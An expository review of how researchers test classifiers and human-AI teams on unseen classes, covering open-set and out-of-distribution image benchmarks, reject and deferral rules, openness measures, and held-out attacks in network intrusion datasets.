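# Testing human-AI teams on unseen classes: known and unknown splits in vision and security benchmarks

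## What is an unseen class, and what should a human-AI team do when it meets one?

An unseen class is a category that appears when a classifier is in use but was missing from its training examples. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or network traffic, into a fixed list of categories. In most applications the list goes out of date, for example when a new skin condition reaches the clinic or somebody writes a new kind of malware. To test how well a classifier and the person working with it perform when this happens, researchers usually take a labelled dataset, train the classifier on some of its categories, and keep the others back for the test.

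Suppose somebody trains a neural network on images of the handwritten digits 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and then shows it a 5. The network has five outputs, one per digit, and its last layer, the softmax, turns them into positive scores that add up to 1. The network picks the digit with the largest score, so it has to label the 5 as one of the five trained digits. Sun and Dong (2023), in *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition*, attribute this problem to the softmax layer, which takes no account of classes outside the trained list. The wrong label can also get a high score, because softmax scores are relative. A 5 that looks somewhat like a 3 and hardly at all like the other four digits can get 0.95 for "3".

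*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) tested a classifier for the ten digits on images that contained no digits. The classifier's top score averaged 86% on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, and 92% on notMNIST, a set of printed letters.

A known class is a category whose labelled examples the AI learned from. An unknown class, also called "unseen" or "novel", is one that was left out of its training and appears only at test time. These terms describe only the AI's training, so a 5 is unknown to the network above but familiar to people. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) defines the closed-set assumption as treating a model's known classes as the only ones, and the open-set assumption as allowing for others. He adds that the set of unknown classes is unbounded, though in a benchmark it is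 limited to the classes the experimenter chose to hold back.

### Four tasks and two kinds of shift

Several research fields study unfamiliar inputs under confusingly similar names. Open-set recognition asks a system to label inputs from known classes correctly and flag inputs from unknown classes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of training on six digits and treating the other four as unknown. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) gives a security example, website fingerprinting, in which a classifier recognises common sites such as Google or Facebook by their traffic patterns and must also handle traffic from every other site.

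Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging inputs that do not come from the model's training distribution, whatever the cause. A standard test trains a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, then tests it on CIFAR-10 images mixed with images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Yang and colleagues argue that for ordinary classifiers this is the same problem as open-set recognition, and that the two fields differ mainly in how they build their tests. Open-set researchers split one dataset by class, while OOD researchers add a second dataset. This matters because a second dataset usually differs from the first in framing, background and resolution as well as in its categories.

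Anomaly detection looks for departures from a defined "normal" and does not sort the normal inputs any further. In factory inspection, the usual example, the system learns what one product should look like and flags defects. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) says that anomaly detection also allows for a few unlabeled anomalies in the training data, while the other fields assume clean data. One-class classification trains on a single category, such as images of the digit 7, and flags the other nine digits. The survey treats it as the extreme case of open-set recognition, with only one known class.

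These tasks involve two ways that test data can differ from training data. Semantic shift is a change in which categories appear. Covariate shift is a change in how inputs from the same categories look, for example because they have a different style or come from a different sensor or network. For a classifier trained on photographs of dogs and cats, a drawing of a dog is a covariate shift and a photograph of a fox is a semantic shift.

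If X is the input and Y is its label, covariate shift changes P(X) but not P(Y | X). Papers disagree about how to define semantic shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) defines it as a change in P(Y | X) while P(X) stays fixed, whereas Yang and colleagues note that a change in the labels naturally changes the inputs too. The second account fits held-out classes better, because if foxes are held out, pictures of them are new inputs as well as having a new label.

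People disagree about whether a system should reject a covariate shift. Most users would want the drawn dog labeled "dog", though in medicine they may prefer a model that rejects anything unlike its training images. The two shifts also interfere with each other. *TrustLoRA* (2025) reports that a network trained on CIFAR-10 had trouble telling known classes from unseen ones when the images of the known classes had changed in appearance.

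### The reject option

The obvious remedy is to let the classifier decline to answer. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) describe the standard way to do this in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*. A confidence function gives every input a score, very often just the top softmax score. A component called the rejector then compares that score with a threshold and withholds the classifier's label if the score is below it.

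When the predicted probabilities are correct, the best threshold for refusing depends on the penalties for errors and refusals. Suppose a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and a refusal has a penalty of 0.1. If the best label has probability p, answering has an average penalty of 1 − p, so refusing is better whenever p is below 0.9. This is Chow's rule, from 1957. Its premise fails for an unknown class, because every label on the list has a true probability of zero, whatever the softmax outputs.

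A rejector can wrongly accept an unknown, which then gets a known label, or wrongly reject a known, which wastes somebody's time. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. For example, a test set might have five images from known classes, with top scores of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and four from unknown classes, with top scores of 0.96, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40. If the system accepts every image that scores 0.90 or higher, it accepts four of the five known images and one of the four unknown ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 accepts all five known images and two unknown ones.

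With "known" as the positive class, the true positive rate is the share of known images accepted, and the false positive rate is the share of unknown images accepted. These rates are 80% and 25% at the higher threshold, and 100% and 50% at the lower. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn known image scores higher than a randomly drawn unknown one. The nine images make twenty such pairs, and the known image scores higher in sixteen of them, so the AUROC is 0.80. Perfect separation would give 1, and a score no better than chance would give about 0.5.

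Papers commonly report the AUROC together with the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, but they differ on which inputs count as positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the detector ODIN, counts known inputs as positive. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) counts unknown inputs as positive, so its false positives are known inputs wrongly flagged. In the example, keeping every known image lets in 50% of the unknown ones, while catching every unknown image throws out 60% of the known ones. The AUROC is 0.80 under both conventions, provided the direction of the score is also reversed. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found both conventions in use and some papers that don't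 state which one they follow.

When unknowns are the positive class, the false positive rate is the share of known images rejected as unknown, so a team can use it to estimate the human's workload. *Open Horizons* (2025) sets its detectors to reject 95% of unknown images. With image features from CLIP, a model pretrained on pictures and text, and one common scoring method, the AUROC was 87% and the false positive rate 38%. The human would have to review more than a third of the known images.

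The AUROC also doesn't show how hard it is to choose a threshold. The overconfident digit classifier of 2016 had an AUROC of 96% on Omniglot and 85% on notMNIST because, although its scores were poor as probabilities, real digits tended to score higher than the unknown images. But somebody has to choose the threshold before the unknowns arrive. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, trained on CIFAR-10, at a single threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the CIFAR-10 images. At that threshold, it missed 4% of the images from TinyImageNet, another photograph collection, and 51% of the house numbers in SVHN, even though its AUROC on SVHN was 90%.

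### Ambiguous inputs and new ones

A classifier's prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. A badly written digit may look like both a 1 and a 4, which makes it hard to choose the right label. Or the digit may be a 5 when the classifier has no label for 5. Ruggieri and Pugnana distinguish ambiguity rejection, which abstains close to the boundary between known classes, from novelty rejection, which abstains far from the training data. A novelty rejector can, for example, estimate how densely the training examples lie around an input. They cite a medical system that withholds predictions for patients younger than those in its training data.

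A person can resolve an ambiguous digit by choosing between labels the AI already has, but for a digit from an unseen class, they must notice that none of those labels applies and, if possible, supply the right one. The top softmax score mostly measures ambiguity, so it detects an unseen class only if the new inputs happen to fall between known classes.

Many unseen classes lie far from the training data, but some resemble known classes, and these are the easiest to mistake for something familiar. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on digits and tested it on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. The AUROC was 0.97, but the network was still almost certain about some of the clothes and unsure about some malformed digits. In *Known Meets Unknown*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) held out half the classes in each of three industrial datasets. They explain that unknown inputs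 can get high confidence because their features overlap with those of a known class. The uncertainty measure they designed was much less effective where classes overlapped, so they had to add two further stages of classification after it.

### Handing the case to a person

A rejected input still needs an answer. Deferral passes it to a human, and the simplest policy sends over everything below the threshold. Learning to defer is more ambitious: it trains the rejector with the human's expected accuracy in view. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, state the ideal rule. Write x for the input, y for its correct label and h for the human's answer. The system should defer when

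P(h = y | x) > max P(y | x),

that is, when the human's chance of being right exceeds the probability of the AI's best label. If that label has probability 0.70, the case should go to a person who gets 85% of such cases right. It should stay with the AI if the person gets only 60% right, however unsure the AI is.

The difficulty comes from how the two estimates are learned. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the usual setup, in which each training example contains an input, its correct label among K known classes, and the expert's answer. The network has K + 1 outputs, one for each known class and one for "defer", and training raises the "defer" output on examples the expert got right.

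Such a system has seen no 5s in training, so it has no data on how well the AI or the human classifies them. When it is shown the 5, it decides whether to defer by extrapolating from the training images that the 5 resembles. If the expert was poor at 3s, the system has learned to keep 3-like images for itself, and it will also keep a 5 that looks like a 3. It should defer if the human has any chance of classifying the 5 correctly, because the AI has none. The formal set-up also draws the expert's answers from the same K labels, so the expert has no way to answer "5".

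Some indirect evidence suggests that learned deferral rules are unreliable on data unlike their training data. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared two learned deferral methods with five methods that put a threshold on an uncertainty estimate. The task was to find glaucoma in about 101,000 photographs of the back of the eye. When they added noise to the test images, one of the learned methods kept deferring images that the classifier would have got right. Some of the threshold methods did better, though one based on dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) did badly throughout. Noise changes the images but not the classes (a covariate shift), so the result applies to unseen classes only by analogy.

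The hope for such a team is complementary performance, meaning that the team does better than either the human or the AI alone. Unknown classes may be a good opportunity to achieve it. Suppose a test has 100 images, 20 of them from unknown classes. The AI labels 76 of the 80 known images correctly and none of the unknown ones, for a total of 76. The person labels 80% of both the known and the unknown images correctly, for a total of 80. A rejector that deferred exactly the 20 unknown images to the person would raise the team's total to 92. A rejector that deferred only five of the unknown images and nothing else would raise it to 80, no better than the person working alone.

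People may be able to help because they know things the dataset does not contain. A doctor, for example, may have looked after a patient for years or be able to order another test. Sun and Dong mention work that assumes open-set recognition is hard for algorithms and easy for humans. This is plausible for digits and household objects, but less so for rare birds or network packets.

However, the rejector has to work out where the human is better than the AI. Nalisnick and colleagues prove in general form that when the human's advantage rests on information the rejector cannot observe, even the best possible rejector will usually send some cases to the wrong member of the team. Familiarity with a class that the AI never saw is plausibly such an advantage. The person may not know the class either, so some experiments set aside another group of classes meant to be new to both.

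## How are image datasets split into known and unknown classes?

The simplest method takes the known and unknown classes from a single dataset. The standard CIFAR-10 test trains a network on six of the ten classes, for example airplane, bird, cat, frog, ship and truck, and treats the other four (automobile, deer, dog and horse) as unknown.

*Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual set of benchmark splits, which goes back to a 2018 paper by Neal and colleagues. MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN each have six known classes and four unknown ones. TinyImageNet, a 200-class sample of the large photograph collection ImageNet, has 20 known and 180 unknown. There are 210 ways to choose six classes from ten, and papers usually draw five of these splits at random and average the results. The unknown images must be kept out of tuning as well as training, so Vaze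 and colleagues chose their training settings using only images from known classes.

### Unknowns from other datasets

In CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, the known classes are the four vehicles in CIFAR-10 (airplane, automobile, ship and truck), and the unknowns come from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred classes. *Class Anchor Clustering* (2020) describes the unknowns as 10 or 50 animal classes, but Vaze and colleagues list the bicycle among them. They also object that nobody can tell whether a network in this test is responding to a new kind of object or only to low-level differences between the two datasets' images.

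This objection applies even more when all the unknowns come from an unrelated dataset, such as SVHN or MNIST when CIFAR-10 is the known set. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) adds that these small datasets have low-resolution images and few classes, so results on them may not carry over to realistic conditions.

*BackMix* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how much the source of the unknowns can matter. Its experiment used 12 known classes from COCO, a photograph collection in which annotators have outlined every object. The classifier's AUROC was 67% when the unknowns came from 6 other COCO classes. With the same classifier and known images, it was 75% when the unknowns came from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. The classes and the style of photograph both changed, so the experiment doesn't show which of them made the second test easier.

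Changing the backgrounds had a clearer effect. When the experimenters put unrelated backgrounds behind the known objects at test time, the AUROC fell from 67% to 59%. The network had evidently learned to recognise objects partly by their surroundings. Training it on objects with shuffled backgrounds raised the AUROC on these altered images from 59% to 84%, but on ordinary photographs by only about two points.

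Unknowns that look very different from the known classes to a person aren't always easier for a network to detect. Vaze and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 and tested it against three sets of unknowns. The AUROC was 83% for house numbers, 78% for CIFAR-10 photographs and 74% for random noise.

### Openness

Scheirer and colleagues set out the problem of open-set recognition formally in 2013, and proposed a number for how open a test is. *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) quotes their formula:

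openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (target classes + test classes))

The target classes are the classes the system should recognise, and the test classes are all the classes that appear in the test. In the image benchmarks, the target classes are the training classes. For six known classes out of ten, openness is 1 − √(12/16), or about 0.13. For CIFAR+10 it is 1 − √(8/18), or 0.33, and for CIFAR+50, 1 − √(8/58), or 0.63. Openness is 0 if no unknown classes appear.

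*Class Anchor Clustering* and *Open-set Recognition via Augmentation-based Similarity Learning* (2022) use this formula and get the values above. *Class-Specific Semantic Reconstruction for Open Set Recognition* (2022) also uses it, keeping 15 known classes from CIFAR-100 and increasing the unknown classes from 15 to 85, which raises openness from 18% to 49%. Not every paper uses this formula, and the survey *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) proposes a recalibrated version.

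*Informed Mixing* (2025) gives the formula for openness as √(2k/(k + u)), where k is the number of known classes and u the number of unknown ones. This looks like a misprint, because it gives 1.10 for the CIFAR-10 split and gets smaller as unknown classes are added. The original formula in this notation is 1 − √(2k/(2k + u)).

*Toward an Efficient Multi-class Classification in an Open Universe* (2015) defines openness more simply, as the share of all labels that are missing from training. This gives 0.40 for the CIFAR-10 split, 0.71 for CIFAR+10 and 0.93 for CIFAR+50. These values differ considerably from Scheirer's, but both measures depend only on the ratio of unknown to known classes, so they rank splits in the same order.

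Neither measure reflects how similar the classes are. The table lists Scheirer's openness alongside the AUROC that Vaze and colleagues got with a simple detector, the maximum logit. A logit is one of the network's outputs before the softmax, and the detector flags an image as unknown if its largest logit is low.

| Benchmark | Known classes | Unknown classes | Openness | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
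| MNIST | 6 | 4 | 0.13 | 99.3 |
| SVHN | 6 | 4 | 0.13 | 97.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 4 | 0.13 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 | 10 | 0.33 | 97.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 180 | 0.57 | 83.0 |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 | 50 | 0.63 | 96.5 |

CIFAR+50 is the most open test in the table, yet it has a higher score than CIFAR-10, one of the least open. This is probably because telling trucks from animals is easier than telling cats from dogs.

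### Choosing unknowns by similarity

Vaze and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark to control how similar the unknown classes are to the known ones. Its four parts cover ImageNet, birds, cars and aircraft.

In the ImageNet part, the known classes are the 1,000 categories of ImageNet-1K, the standard version, and the candidates for unknown classes are about 10,000 other categories from the full collection. WordNet, a database of English words, arranges all these categories in a tree, in which "elephant" comes under "mammal" and "mammal" under "vertebrate". For each candidate, the researchers added up the number of steps through the tree to each known class. They then picked 1,000 candidates with low totals as the hard unknowns and 1,000 with high totals as the easy ones. A candidate can be very close to one known class and still have a high total, which is a weakness of this method.

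The bird split uses CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species whose images are labeled for 312 visible attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Each species is represented by a list of 312 frequencies, one for each attribute, and the similarity of two species is the cosine of the angle between their lists. An unknown species is considered harder the more similar it is to the closest known one. The final split was chosen from a million random selections of 100 known species because it made the unknown species hardest.

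The researchers split the aircraft classes using the hierarchy of names. If the A330-200 is known, the A330-300 is a hard unknown, because it is a different variant of the same family. An easy unknown comes from a manufacturer that is absent from training. For cars, a hard unknown has the same make, model and body type as a known car but a different year. The researchers admit that car names are a rough guide to how similar two cars look.

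With the maximum logit, the AUROC was 88% on the easy split and 79% on the hard split for birds, 91% and 82% for aircraft, and 79% and 73% for ImageNet. The easy and hard ImageNet splits have the same openness, 0.18, because each has 1,000 known and 1,000 unknown classes. The researchers also drew unknown ImageNet classes at random. Increasing their number from 1,000 to 10,000 raised openness from 0.18 to 0.59 but lowered the AUROC by only about 0.6 points, roughly a tenth of the difference between easy and hard. This is much better evidence against openness as a measure of difficulty than the table is, because the known classes stayed the same.

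Pretraining can spoil such a split. Networks for recognising birds or cars usually start from weights trained on ImageNet, which has overlapping classes, so the network may already have learned about the "unknown" ones. Vaze and colleagues instead started from weights trained on Places, a collection of scenes. They couldn't do the same for every network in their ImageNet comparison, and one of them, a vision transformer that had seen some of the unknown categories in pretraining, did better than its accuracy would predict.

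A more serious problem is that many images labeled unknown contain objects from known classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked 400 random images from each of a dozen test sets used with ImageNet-1K in *In or Out?*. They found known-class objects in 42% of the images from the benchmark's hard ImageNet set and 53% of those from its easy set. Some of the unknown classes overlap with known ones, as "rainbow lorikeet" does with "lorikeet", and some images happen to include a known object.

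The test penalises good classifiers when an image of an unknown class also contains an object from a known class. One test image shows a flying fox, a true unknown, with some oranges behind it. A strong network recognised the oranges, which are a known class, and its confidence was counted as an error. A weaker network mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was so low that it got credit for rejecting the image.

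Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that building a clean and difficult test set requires checking the images by hand. They inspected every image in their own set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), which has 5,879 images from 64 classes. They chose the classes for variety and difficulty because no one can randomly sample everything that might turn up. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) instead uses WordNet to divide closely related ImageNet labels into known and unknown classes for its test set, ImageNet-X. Both groups come from the same collection, so they differ less in photographic style.

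### Accuracy on known classes

Vaze and colleagues found that networks that are more accurate on their known classes also tend to be better at detecting unknown ones. One might expect the opposite, since a very accurate network could be overfitted to its known classes. Across the small benchmarks, accuracy on the known classes and AUROC on the unknown ones had a correlation of 0.95. Across various networks trained on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 for the hard unknowns and 0.63 for the easy ones.

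The figure of 0.95 probably overstates the relationship, since it pools several datasets and an easy dataset tends to produce both high accuracy and high AUROC. But the link also holds within a single dataset. On TinyImageNet, longer training, stronger image augmentation and other standard improvements raised accuracy from 64% to 84% and AUROC from 70% to 83%. Across all the variants tested on that dataset, the correlation was 0.93.

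These improvements cast doubt on several years of reported progress. Papers had compared new methods with a softmax baseline that scored 58% on TinyImageNet, using networks trained for only 30 passes through the data. With proper training and the maximum logit, the plain classifier did about as well as the best specialised method. When that method received the same training improvements, the average difference between the two was 0.03 points.

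They suggest two reasons for the link. The first is that a more accurate network tends to be better calibrated, so its low confidence is a more reliable sign that something is wrong. This makes the link plausible, but good calibration on the known classes doesn't guarantee good calibration on others. The second is that, during training, the network's internal features grow larger in magnitude for known images than for unknown ones. The logits preserve much of this difference but the softmax removes it, so they recommend using the logit.

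### Variation between random splits

Scores also depend on which classes the experimenter draws. In experiments by Vaze and colleagues, the AUROC of the softmax baseline had a standard deviation of 1.3 points across five splits of CIFAR-10 and 1.4 points across five splits of TinyImageNet. For OSRCI, a method that trains on artificially generated unknowns, the standard deviation was about 3 points on both SVHN and TinyImageNet. Accuracy on TinyImageNet varied more, by 3 to 5 points, depending on which 20 classes the network learned.

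If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, an average over five splits has a standard error of about 0.7. Many reported improvements are smaller than that. In *Boosting Open Set Recognition Performance through Modulated Representation Learning*, Kundu, Patil and Jaja (2025) added a new training schedule to three existing methods and tested them on four small benchmarks. The changes in AUROC ranged from −0.2 to +0.5 points. Testing two methods on the same splits removes some of the noise, so a small gain within one paper can still be real.

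Comparisons between papers are less reliable. ARPL, a well-known specialised method, has an AUROC of 96.5% on CIFAR+10 in the tables of Vaze and colleagues but 91.3% in *BackMix*. Differences in the network, the training or the choice of classes could each explain the gap.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Scores on the small benchmarks have barely changed since 2021. The best results in the comparison by Kundu and colleagues are 94.6% on CIFAR-10, 98.3% on CIFAR+10, 97.0% on CIFAR+50 and 83.6% on TinyImageNet, all within a point of the maximum logit's scores in 2021. Their schedule helped more on the Semantic Shift Benchmark, where it raised ARPL's score on the hard bird classes from 75.5% to 79.5%, about the same as the maximum logit's earlier score.

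There has been more progress with large networks trained on ImageNet. A classifier computes the logit for a class by multiplying each feature by a weight for that class and adding up the results. Features with small weights barely affect the total, even if they are very unusual for that class. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares an image's features, both before and after weighting, with the averages for the predicted class. It then multiplies this similarity by a rescaled version of the largest logit.

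On NINCO, COSTARR's AUROC was 82% with ResNet-50, an older network, and 91% with Hiera-H, a much newer one. The softmax score's AUROC was 77% and 84% with the same networks. The maximum logit did worse than the softmax score on NINCO with all five networks tested, so the advantage Vaze and colleagues found for it on small benchmarks does not hold generally. Rabinowitz and colleagues kept the Semantic Shift Benchmark's ImageNet sets out of their main results because the sets overlap with known classes.

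Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, compared 14 existing test sets using a strong classifier, EVA02-L, and 21 detectors. They set each detector to accept 95% of known images and measured the share of unknown images it also accepted. The best detector for each test set accepted 17% of the unknowns in NINCO, 30% in the easy ImageNet set of the Semantic Shift Benchmark and 33% in the hard one. These figures are somewhat optimistic, since someone using such a system couldn't pick the detector after seeing the unknowns. The easy and hard sets also include images that contain known objects, which may be why the two sets look about equally difficult.

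The researchers then made a much harder test from ImageNet's labelling mistakes. They started with validation images that an earlier relabelling project could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes. Annotators identified what each image showed and kept it only if they could agree on a specific class outside the list. One image shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. The test contains 655 images from 522 classes. These images were collected in the same way as the known ones, so a detector can't rely on a difference in photographic style. They are also unusually confusing, since people had already mistaken them for known classes.

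On this set, even the best detector for EVA02-L accepted 65% of the unknowns. The researchers also tested CLIP and similar models, which can compare an image with the names of known classes and a list of other names. When the list held the correct names of the 522 unknown classes, the models wrongly accepted 14% of the images on average. When a language model generated plausible names instead, they accepted 59%. These models can therefore often separate known from unknown classes if the list includes the names of the unknown classes.

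### Unknowns accepted with high confidence

An average over all unknowns can hide confident errors, which matter most to a human-AI team because a person will probably never review them.

*Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) measures these errors separately. It reports the share of unknown images that the system accepts as known, among those to which the classifier gives a confidence of at least 0.9. For birds, a classifier with a softmax threshold accepted 16% of all unknown images but 44% of the high-confidence ones. The classifier used features from DINOv2, a large pretrained network that turns an image into a list of features.

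They also claim that a stronger encoder can make the problem worse. On the aircraft test, replacing ResNet-50 with DINOv2 raised the share of known images that the system accepted and labelled correctly from 10% to 50%, but it also raised the share of high-confidence unknowns that the system accepted from 48% to 87%.

This is weak evidence for the claim. A system that gets only 10% of known aircraft right is hardly usable, so it makes a poor baseline. Each encoder also has its own group of high-confidence unknowns, so the two percentages describe different images. With a softmax threshold, the same confidence score determines both whether an image belongs to the group and whether the system accepts it, so the result depends heavily on the threshold. The comparison still shows that better features don't remove the problem.

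However, a stronger encoder did better in tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues. The best detector for ResNet-50 missed 80% of their very difficult unknowns, while the best detector for DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, missed 64%. Both findings could be true, since a stronger encoder might miss fewer unknowns overall but be more confident about the ones it misses.

Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called EGUR-A, which checks whether there is enough evidence that an image belongs to its predicted class. It measures how close the image is to training examples of that class, whether another class fits nearly as well, whether the image's nearest neighbours have the same label, and how the image compares with the average of each class. EGUR-A uses the weakest of these results, so a good result can't make up for a bad one. It then combines that result with a measure of how far the image's features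 depart from the general pattern of the training data.

For a fair comparison, every detector was set to reject the same share of known images. EGUR-A accepted 20% of the high-confidence unknown birds, 7% of the high-confidence unknown aircraft and 34% of the hard ImageNet unknowns. The softmax threshold accepted 26%, 33% and 85%. Much of the gain comes from the measure of general fit, since ViM, an older detector that uses a similar idea, accepted 25%, 10% and 36%. The ImageNet figures are the least certain, because those unknowns come from the set in which Bitterwolf and colleagues found many known objects.

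These settings give the human a heavy workload. Every system in the comparison rejected 41% of the known birds and 70% of the known aircraft, so a person would have to review most of the aircraft the AI had been trained to recognise.

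## How are network attacks split into known and unknown, and what do the datasets distort?

Security researchers build the same kind of test from recorded network traffic. The known classes are harmless traffic and some types of attack, and the unknown classes are other attacks. Papers often call these unknown classes "zero-day" attacks. Strictly, a zero-day attack exploits a software flaw that defenders don't yet know about, but the held-out attacks in these datasets are mostly old and well documented. *Zero Day Attacks* (2026) also objects that detectors described as catching zero-day attacks often just catch unusual behaviour.

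### Flow records and attack labels

Computers send data in small packets. A flow, or connection, is a sequence of packets between two addresses, with a definite start and end. A flow record summarises it in one row of numbers. UCI's *Intrusion Detector Learning*, the task description for the 1999 KDD Cup contest, lists the fields of such a record, including the duration, the service contacted (such as web or remote login), the bytes sent each way, the number of failed logins, and the number of connections to the same machine in the past two seconds. The contest's dataset, KDD'99, has 41 fields per record, and many newer datasets have about 80.

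Each record is also labeled either "normal" or with the name of one attack. The attacks in KDD'99 fall into four groups. Denial-of-service (DoS) attacks overload a machine so that nobody else can use it, and probes search a network for weak points. Remote-to-local (R2L) attacks give an outsider access to a machine, and user-to-root (U2R) attacks give an ordinary user full control of one. DoS attacks and probes usually make many connections in a short time, so they show up in the counts. R2L and U2R attacks normally need only one connection and are contained in the data it carries, most of which the record leaves out.

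People can't recognise an attack in a flow record the way they recognise a fox in a photograph. In *Network Intrusion Datasets*, a survey of 89 public datasets, Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025) note that even experts may struggle to verify the labels, and that an anomaly on one network can be harmless on another. Real traffic is also confidential, so most public datasets come from laboratory networks, where the experimenters launch the attacks themselves. In some of the best-known datasets, they labelled flows by the attacker's address and the time of the attack, which makes the address and the time almost perfect predictors of the label.

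### Ways to hold out an attack

KDD'99 comes with a split between known and unknown attacks. Its training data contain 24 types of attack, and its test data add another 14. NSL-KDD, a cleaned version that Tavallaee and colleagues published in 2009, has the same split, so everyone who uses its official files tests on the same unknown attacks. However, UCI warns that the KDD'99 test data also have a different probability distribution from the training data. Known attacks may therefore look different at test time too, which adds a covariate shift to the semantic shift from the new attack types.

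Another method leaves out one attack at a time. With six families of attack, the researcher trains six detectors, each on all but one family, and tests each detector on the family left out of its training. *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection* (2021) evaluated detectors on withheld attacks and called the resulting score the Zero-day Detection Rate. Its detectors handled most of the withheld attacks but did badly on some whose features differed greatly from those of the other attacks.

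Researchers can also choose one fixed set of unknown classes. *RPM-Net* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this with CIC-IDS2017, a dataset with 14 types of attack that the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded over five days. It uses five known classes (harmless traffic and four attacks), two classes for validation and four unknown classes.

The difficulty of the test depends on whether the researcher holds out one type of attack or a whole family. CIC-IDS2017 includes several DoS tools, such as Hulk, GoldenEye and Slowloris. A detector that has never seen Slowloris may still recognise it if the other DoS tools remain in the training data.

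Many of these studies also define success differently from open-set recognition. They count an unknown attack as detected if the system labels it an attack of any kind, even if the system cannot tell that it is new. An analyst would see the alert in either case, though perhaps under the wrong name. If the system labels the attack "normal", probably nobody will look at it.

The method used to label attacks "unknown" has to be different in kind from the detector's own method. *A Cross-Dataset based Zero-Day Intrusion Detection System* (2026) reports 99% accuracy in detecting novel attacks, but its evaluation labelled a flow "zero-day" if a distance measure reached a threshold. The figure therefore mainly shows that the system can reproduce a distance rule.

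### Results on held-out attacks

In *Jev-IDS*, Severo, Quincozes and Dias (2026) drew 2,000 flows from the test file of the official NSL-KDD split: 874 normal and 1,126 attacks, including 300 of types absent from the training file. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on the entire training file. Its recall, the share of attacks it caught, was 76% on the known types and 26% on the new ones. Its overall accuracy works out at about 78%, which hides the poor result on new attacks because they make up only 15% of the test.

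An isolation forest, an anomaly detector trained only on normal flows, did better on the new attacks. It caught 57% of them, while both forests raised false alarms on about 2% of the normal flows.

The random forest missed attacks partly because of its threshold. It flagged a flow only if the estimated probability of an attack was at least 0.5, but its AUROC for separating attacks from normal flows was 96%. Many of the attacks it missed must therefore have scored higher than most normal flows.

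Severo and colleagues focused on two pretrained models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of written answers. Each model received a flow as text, with one labelled example from each of the five traffic categories (normal and four groups of attack). Jev caught 79% of the known attacks and 75% of the new ones, while Gemini caught 87% of the known attacks and 71% of the new ones. The paper's abstract reports a higher figure of 84% for Jev on new attacks, which comes from a separate pilot with 300 flows.

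These results aren't directly comparable with the random forest's, because Jev raised false alarms on about 5% of the normal flows. NSL-KDD may also have been in the pretraining data of both Jev and Gemini, since it has been public for so long. Both models did badly on new R2L attacks, which are hidden in a connection's data. Across tests with different numbers of examples, Jev caught 15% to 26% of these attacks and Gemini caught at most 7%.

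Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, used a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 and left six attack families out of the training data, one at a time. Each detector had to separate attacks from harmless traffic, with a threshold set to flag 1% of the harmless flows. When the training data included all six families, every detector caught at least 99.9% of the attacks. The table shows the percentage of each family's flows caught when that family was left out, averaged over five runs.

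| Family held out | Test flows per run | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoS | 5,000 | 98.8 | 97.9 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Distributed DoS | 5,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Port scan | 2,309 | 48.1 | 9.7 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Brute force | 2,080 | 57.3 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| Botnet | 221 | 94.0 | 20.6 | 28.5 | 17.6 |
| Web attack | 32 | 58.8 | 8.7 | 16.3 | 6.2 |
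| Average of families | | 76.2 | 40.2 | 25.8 | 22.8 |

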